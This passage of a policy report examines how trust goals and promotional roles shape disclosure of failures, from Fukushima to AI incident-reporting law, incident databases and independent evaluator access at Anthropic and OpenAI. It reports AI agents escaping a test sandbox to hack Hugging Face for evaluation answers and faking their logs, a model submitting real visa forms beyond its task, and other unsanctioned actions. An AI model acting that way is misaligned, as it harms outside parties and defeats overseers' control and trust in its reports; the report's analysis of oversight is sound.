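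Japan shows how fear of alarming the public can delay safety improvements as well as disclosure. Its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO ordered more research but did not raise the plant's defences. It gave the regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that height disabled the plant.

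The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that regulators had asked power companies to help write the justification for leaving long power failures out of the safety guidelines. TEPCO had said that its plants were safe. In October 2012 its own reform group admitted the company had feared that if it strengthened the plants against severe accidents, residents might conclude that they were unsafe as they stood, and opponents might use the work in lawsuits or in demands for a shutdown.

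In September 2012, the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was outside the economy ministry and could require operators to bring old plants up to new standards.

These four cases show that bodies with a promotional role have hidden or delayed bad news, but not how often they do so. We know about them largely because they ended in disaster or a political fight, and a body that quietly reported its failures would attract little attention. Concern for public confidence was only one of several motives. TEPCO would have had to pay for a sea wall, and a halt to beef exports would have hurt farmers whatever the public thought. The evidence on motive is strongest for BSE and Fukushima, where the inquiry or the company identified fear of public alarm as a motive.

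### Why officials respond differently

Guilfoyle borrows the statistician Donald Wheeler's idea that people under pressure to meet a target can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Officials in these cases did all three, and some also published late or avoided the subject.

| Response | Where officials used it | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the service | Police foot patrols; VA managers acting on complaints | Fewer failures to disclose |
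| Publicity | Policing Pledge advertisements; London newsletters | The public hears mostly about successes |
| Narrower definitions | Robbery victims made to prove their reports; burglaries recorded as thefts | The failure disappears even from internal records |
| Delay | The updated reactor study; early information about BSE | The public learns too late to protect itself |
| Silence and inaction | Tsunami defences at Fukushima | The public learns nothing and the danger remains |

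The police confidence target and the VA score mainly led to fixing problems and seeking publicity. Targets that staff could meet by changing their own records led to narrower definitions, and the worst delays and silences came from bodies that promoted an industry. With so few cases this is only a pattern, but it fits the formula for the benefits ministry, in which the chance of exposure determines whether hiding a failure benefits the ministry. A burglary victim knows about the burglary and may tell a survey interviewer, whereas only TEPCO and a small circle of experts knew about the tsunami estimate.

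Political scientists offer two main explanations. The first, from Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011), is that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because people notice and remember losses more than equal gains. Hood distinguishes three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. Officials use presentational strategies to change how people see a failure. The benefits ministry, for example, could call its 1,200 wrong refusals "processing delays". They use agency strategies to move responsibility to someone else, as the ministry would if it hired a contractor to take the complaints. They use policy strategies to choose procedures that leave nobody to blame, such as a rule that caseworkers must always follow the software.

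This theory predicts that a trust goal will do the most harm when it makes one official personally responsible for any fall in the trust score. It also explains why a government that publishes more information may not become more open, because officials who expect critics to read their records may write less down.

Under Daniel Carpenter's theory of agency reputation, seeking public confidence can lead an agency to behave better. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he argues that agencies gain power and independence when the audiences they depend on believe they are competent, honest, fair and technically expert. What an agency wants to disclose then depends on what it wants to be known for. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. After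 doctors elsewhere linked the drug to severe birth defects, the FDA became famous for its vigilance, and Congress gave it more power.

An agency with a reputation for vigilance can gain by announcing that a product is dangerous, because the announcement shows that it is paying attention. It gains less if it approved the product, since the warning also exposes its own mistake. This may explain why the National Transportation Safety Board could be blunter about ValuJet than the FAA was. The board, unlike the FAA, had not certified the airline, and its reputation depended on finding the causes of accidents.

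A strong reputation can also encourage silence. Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom (2013) studied how Israel's banking regulator responded to criticism in the press. The regulator tended to respond where its reputation was weak and to say nothing where it was strong. An AI regulator that the public already trusted might therefore feel the least need to explain a failure.

The two theories conflict less than they seem to. A ministry that has promised the public safe AI will treat each failure as a broken promise and look for ways to avoid blame. A ministry with the same software and trust score that has instead promised to find and correct failures can present a report of the same failure as evidence that it is doing its job. After BSE, Phillips recommended something close to the second promise, arguing that the government could earn trust only by being open, including about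 what it did not know.

### AI bodies that promote and oversee

Several governments now make one organisation responsible for both promoting AI and testing it. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and for much of the campaign to make the country the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The US Department of Commerce promotes exports of American AI and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. When the department renamed the center in 2025, it also asked the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

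South Korea's science ministry supports the AI industry and receives safety results from the largest developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and helps companies adopt AI. An American agency's Chief AI Officer promotes AI and can exempt a high-impact system from the safeguards.

The British and American testing bodies only partly resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. They do not license products, so if a model turned out to be dangerous, they would not have approved it. Their staff may build a reputation for finding problems, as Carpenter's theory predicts, and a minister who wanted to bury a result would have to overrule people whose careers depend on that reputation. But the testing bodies have less power than the Commission had, and they often rely on developers' cooperation to test models. An unwelcome report could lose them access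 to the next model and annoy the minister responsible for AI adoption.

Canada may come closer to the older pattern, because its government plans to certify AI products as well as buy them and own shares in some of the companies that make them. Giving certification to a body that neither buys AI nor invests in it would remove two reasons to keep quiet about failures. Even an independent certifier would still have a reason to keep quiet, because it would have its own approvals to defend, so another body would have to investigate failures of the products it had certified.

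## What AI incident rules and databases catch and miss

A legal duty to report a failure can outweigh an official's wish to protect a trust score, but only if the duty covers that failure. Most AI reporting duties in American state and EU law apply only to severe harm, and some have not yet taken effect. Companies and public bodies decide whether to disclose less severe failures, and the public learns about these mainly from the news.

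### Who has to report, and to whom

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, when its SB 53 took effect. The law covers "frontier" developers, which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about four kinds of "critical safety incident", which the statute, as published by CounselStack, defines roughly as follows:

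- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.
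- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

If a thief copied a developer's most advanced model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft unless it led to harm.

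The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs to contain little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, so the public will see at most an anonymised summary that the office must send to the legislature each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027.

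Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. They should therefore bring in the same reports sooner, but not many more of them.

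Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

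According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the European Commission's stated reasons for Article 73 include early warning, accountability, and building public trust through transparency. This gives some support to the rival hypothesis that a trust goal can lead governments to create reporting systems.

The EU's other duty, in Article 55, already applies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

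No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, but existing rules cover some consequences, such as leaks of personal data. Merken and Scarcella add in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that regulators could pursue a company for deception if it advertised its AI as safe while concealing known dangers.

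In October 2026 a new White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, although no statute backs this demand. It also put an official in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Penalty | Who sees the report |
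|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | The state; the public gets an annual summary at most |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation | The state |
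| EU, high-risk systems (mostly postponed) | Providers | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the most far-reaching cases | Each member state decides | National authorities |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The AI Office |
| US federal demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | No specific penalty | Federal officials |

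None of these rules would clearly require the hypothetical benefits ministry to report its 1,200 wrong refusals. The American laws would not apply, because the software is not a frontier model and the refusals caused no bodily injury. If the ministry were in the EU, its software would count as high-risk once the postponed rules took effect, but a report would be due only if the refusals amounted to one of the listed harms, most likely a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

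DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition undefined or vague. An official judged by a trust score could read those terms narrowly and decide, perhaps sincerely, that a misreading of irregular earnings is an ordinary administrative error.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent test of the rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

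At a hearing in the California legislature on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception category could have applied.

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all the conditions in California's AI law. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the breach probably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly.

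In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that they deceived their developer. The incident must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, the condition that Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. They object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident meets such conditions without investigating it, although the purpose of a report is to produce that knowledge. The condition also leaves the first judgement to the developer, which has the most to lose from a report.

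State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, broader bill would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because its focus on the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 could have the same effect. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by the end of November. The first annual summary may therefore list few incidents or none, which readers could easily take as evidence of a safe year.

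California may change the rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to draw up safety regulations. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future breaches might not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes this breach, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

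The same breach led to a report in the EU but no legally required report in California. The wording of the two laws may help explain the difference. A company can be fairly confident that California's definition allows it to stay silent, but it cannot be sure about the EU's, and it risks a much larger fine there if it guesses wrong. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's public statement, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

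This is only one case, and OpenAI gave up little by notifying regulators of something it had already made public. It was less forthcoming about a second incident. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is also investigating Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

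### The visa applications

Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 is better evidence of voluntary candour. According to Hoefer, the company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

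Anthropic was less likely than OpenAI to be exposed if it stayed silent. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI spoke, and might have traced it to its source. A company gains most from hiding a failure when exposure is unlikely, but Anthropic disclosed its failure even though twenty incomplete forms in a government system could have gone unexplained for years.

When Anthropic disclosed the episode, however, every large developer was under scrutiny because of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic was also about to file for a stock market listing, which gives a company reasons to release bad news before investors buy its shares. The episode was also mild, so disclosing it was less damaging than disclosing a serious failure would have been.

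Even so, after Anthropic's candid announcement, the White House task force called for immediate disclosure. That call puts pressure on all developers, including those that had said nothing. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. When KQED covered the Hugging Face breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Their competitors might have had no such incidents or might have kept quiet about them. As in Dye's model, outsiders could not tell which.

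The October guidance would cover both cases. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near miss and gives developers a channel for reporting one. Its definition is much more useful than California's for learning about failures early, but the guidance is voluntary.

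Other disclosures came late. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

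A deadline would not necessarily have prevented such delays. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly can take months to find a failure and still report it on time. This might give a company worried about its reputation a reason not to look hard for failures.

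### What the public databases count

Since the legal reports are confidential, researchers and journalists rely on public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a research project, had 1,597 records by late July 2026. People submit cases and editors add them, mostly based on news coverage. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 entries added between February and April 2026 and warns that not all of them describe events from those months.

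The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It scans mainstream news worldwide every day for incidents and for hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm (OECD (2026)). In 2025 it added an average of about 330 reports a month, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. That is roughly nine times as many as the AI Incident Database added per month in early 2026.

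Much of the difference comes from what each one counts. One entry on the OECD's site concerns a news article about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks. According to the AI-generated note beside it, the article describes no specific attack, but the note still classifies it as a hazard (OECD). Such entries are useful for tracking press concerns, but it would be a mistake to count them as failures.

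Both collections miss what journalists do not hear about. A false arrest caused by facial recognition makes a good story because there is a victim and a police force to name, but a model's deceptive behavior in a laboratory reaches the press only if someone inside talks. The benefits ministry's error would be absent from both collections in May, when one auditor knew of it, and would never appear if the ministry hid it successfully. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent escapes by AI agents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies, and the developers.

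Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, writes that the number of reported AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. AI may be failing more often, which would be unsurprising given how many more people use it, or a larger share of failures may be getting reported. The count alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose that 2,000 failures happen in one year and 100 of them, or 5%, reach the news. If 150 reach the news the next year, there could have been 3,000 failures with the same 5% reported, or the same 2,000 failures with 7.5% reported.

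Incident counts can rise because companies become more candid. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicised further incidents, some of them months old, such as the visa applications from May. Anyone who plotted incidents by the date of the news would have seen a sudden increase in AI misbehaviour, but part of that increase came from companies disclosing more.

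The details of incidents help show whether a rising total reflects greater candour or more harm. Greater candour should mainly add minor incidents and near misses, since deaths and large losses are harder to hide. It should also increase the share of incidents that organisations reveal before anyone else does, and shorten the time between discovery and disclosure. If deaths and court cases rise as fast as everything else, AI is probably doing more harm. A government that watched only the total would be tempted to treat every honest report as a setback, which could discourage its officials from reporting.

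### AI incidents in company filings

Researchers can use the databases to check whether a company told its investors about an incident that is already public. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) did this for companies listed in the United States.

The researchers began with the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026. They excluded most of these, which involved private companies, foreign companies, individuals or organisations that they could not identify with confidence. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Alphabet (86), Meta (81), Tesla (36) and Microsoft (35) accounted for more than three-quarters of them. For each incident, the researchers searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets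 regulator, in the following 12 months. They had registered their main analyses in advance.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven incidents, or 2.3%, as the upper bound for substantive disclosure. They are cautious about the three legal cases because a second coder of the same filings disagreed about all of them. After review, they moved one of the three into the category of specific disclosures, which would raise that count from four to five.

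The general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in the incident in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the others, for example, a company whose chatbot had defamed someone might have warned investors about AI and misinformation in a paragraph that would have read the same without the incident.

To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found none. With a sample that small, they could not rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%. That rate across all 300 undisclosed incidents would mean roughly 21 more disclosures and an overall disclosure rate of about 9%, which is still low. Searching two years of filings instead of one made no difference. Leaving out the five companies with the most incidents raised the rate of substantive disclosure to 7.5%, but left only 53 incidents.

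US securities law requires companies to disclose only what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, so the 98% figure does not show that companies hid that share of their AI failures. A wrong answer from Alphabet's search engine can hurt the person it describes without affecting the company's value. The incidents that companies did disclose to investors tended to be expensive or to end up in court. Zillow, a property company, reported losing about $304 million on a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge connected with its self-driving cars. Companies made no substantive disclosure of any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or of any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

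Every incident in the study was already public, because the database includes only public incidents. A company might have discussed an incident in a press release, a blog post or a call with analysts, but the researchers did not search those. Chincholikar and Chawla say they do not conclude that any company's silence was unlawful. They measured how little an investor could learn about AI failures from the official filings alone.

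For trust goals, the study is useful mainly as a warning about thresholds. Although securities law carries serious penalties and has been enforced for decades, companies named very few AI incidents, probably because most fell below the materiality threshold. (A separate rule gives companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material.) A new AI law with a high threshold could produce almost no reports even if it were well enforced.

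### How to test the effect of a trust goal

Chincholikar and Chawla took a list of failures from one source and checked whether the organisation responsible had disclosed them in another. They did not examine whether trust goals affect disclosure, but a researcher could do so by adapting their method to compare public bodies before and after they acquired a trust goal.

The list of failures would have to come from a source that the body does not control, such as audits, court judgments or complaints to an ombudsman. A news database would be a poor choice because disclosures also end up in the news. Suppose a ministry has 100 failures, discloses 20 and has another 10 exposed by journalists. The database would contain 30 failures, and the ministry would appear to have disclosed two-thirds of them. If it then disclosed only 10, the apparent rate would fall to a half, while the true rate would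 fall from 20% to 10%.

For each failure on the list, the researcher would record whether the body disclosed it before outsiders did, how long after discovery the disclosure came, and how specific the disclosure was. The four categories in the filings study would work well for rating specificity.

The next step would be to compare bodies that acquired a trust goal with similar bodies that did not. Suppose auditors find 100 failures in each group before the goal was introduced and another 100 in each afterwards. Both groups disclosed 30 of the first 100. Of the second 100, the bodies with the goal disclosed 20 and the others disclosed 35. Disclosure fell by 10 percentage points with the goal and rose by 5 without it, so the estimated effect of the goal is a fall of 15 points. A rise relative to the other group would support the rival hypothesis.

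Governments often adopt trust goals after a scandal, and the scandal may also bring in new auditors and reporting rules, which could spoil the comparison. Both groups should therefore be subject to the same laws, which rules out comparing a Canadian ministry with a European one. The goal also has to be one that officials could feel pressure to meet. Finding no effect from a rhetorical aim such as Canada's "north star" would be weak evidence about a ministry that answers for a survey result every autumn.

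The study would need about 290 failures in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a fall in disclosure from 30% to 20%, and more for a before-and-after comparison. If the starting rate were as low as the 2.3% in company filings, detecting a fall by half would take about 2,000 failures in each group.

A simpler test would use only the dates when failures are discovered and disclosed. If officials are protecting a survey score, disclosures should fall in the weeks before interviews begin and rise in the weeks after, while discoveries should continue at much the same rate all year. The US Department of Veterans Affairs might be a suitable place to try this because it has a quarterly trust score, many high-impact uses of AI and an independent inspector general. But quarterly surveys leave little time between survey periods, and a score for the whole department may be too broad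 to concern anyone running an AI system.

Researchers could also run an experiment that asks several hundred officials what they would do about an invented failure, such as the 1,200 wrong refusals, and tells a random half that their unit will be judged on a public confidence score. A second random split could vary the chance that a journalist finds out. The formula for the benefits ministry predicts that the score will reduce disclosure when exposure is unlikely and may increase it when exposure is likely. People are more willing to disclose failures on a questionnaire than under pressure from a minister, so the experiment would probably understate the urge to keep quiet. It would still show whether the score shifts decisions in the predicted direction.

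## Who can publish unfavourable evaluation results

A test result showing that an AI system is less safe than its developer hoped is not usually an incident, so incident-reporting duties don't cover it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they write the summary themselves. Otherwise, the public usually learns of a bad result only if the developer chooses to publish it or the people who ran the test have the right to do so.

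### How a result reaches the public

Suppose the hypothetical benefits ministry had hired an outside laboratory for its June test, which found the old error half as often. The ministry could still protect its confidence score without lying. It could leave claimants with irregular earnings out of the test data, withhold the records of individual claims, delay the laboratory's report until the pollsters had finished, or publish a summary that mentioned only that errors had halved.

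AI developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers safeguards against misuse, users' wellbeing and the model's honesty. System cards can include unfavourable results. Anthropic blamed its models' unsanctioned actions in the summer of 2026 on two failings: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* pointed out that earlier system cards had described both.

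The developer decides what goes into a model's system card, including what outside evaluators found. These evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models they did not build. Apollo looks for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Apollo also lists findings on its own website, in *Scheming research*, so readers can compare them with the card.

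Evaluators who write their own reports may still need permission to publish what they learned. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 after a similar review, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

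### What METR may publish about Anthropic

Anthropic loosened its terms in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a METR team has almost the same access as employees and publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the assessments. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic says it has to withhold some facts because they could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive.

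A few days later, METR published a review under the older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had cut far less from the October review, which it could have vetoed. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen a great deal of other confidential material. Evaluators with wider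 access have better evidence for their conclusions, but the company also has more to remove from their reports.

Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wanted to look safe might make the same cuts, and readers cannot tell which motive led to them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the withheld evidence exists, which partly solves the problem in Dye's model, where a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

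The wording of a summary is harder to police. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

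The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the doubt. It is not clear that Anthropic was trying to reassure anyone, because in September its chief executive had named this acceleration as his first concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

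Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can end its access at will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot ask their supervisors to leave. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and let it use their models for free.

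An evaluator in that position has a reason to keep its host happy, but it also has a reputation to protect, and METR has so far been willing to publish criticism. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of an earlier risk report. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that the company did not punish METR for the criticism.

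Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so experts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If the evaluator publishes only a judgement, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In METR's November study, for example, both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret evidence that most readers will never see.

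### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Delaying publication protects people if a model's safeguards have a flaw that criminals could exploit and OpenAI needs time to repair it. But if the report concerns a model due for release next week, the same delay could mean that customers adopt the model before they learn what the assessors found.

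The scope of the work has already caused a dispute. Transluce agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan, in which six Apollo staff would spend four months finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. They would look for this during training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of the models.

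In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits on its access might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

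A company that narrows the scope of a test has no bad result to redact, and the public would normally never know the test had been narrowed. But Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and it told the public about those limits within three weeks of the announcement. If Apollo had lacked that right, the public could have mistaken an inconclusive report in the spring for a reassuring one.

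In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators the access that employees have. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

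Whoever holds the records of a test decides what outsiders can check. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, information for an independent investigation. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company might have limited that investigation. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. OpenAI had replied to him by referring him to the outside assessments and other documents. A company can therefore use an outside assessment as a reason not to show anyone else the data.

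### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

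OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT staff had never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes that the company fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers also deny leaking to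 a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

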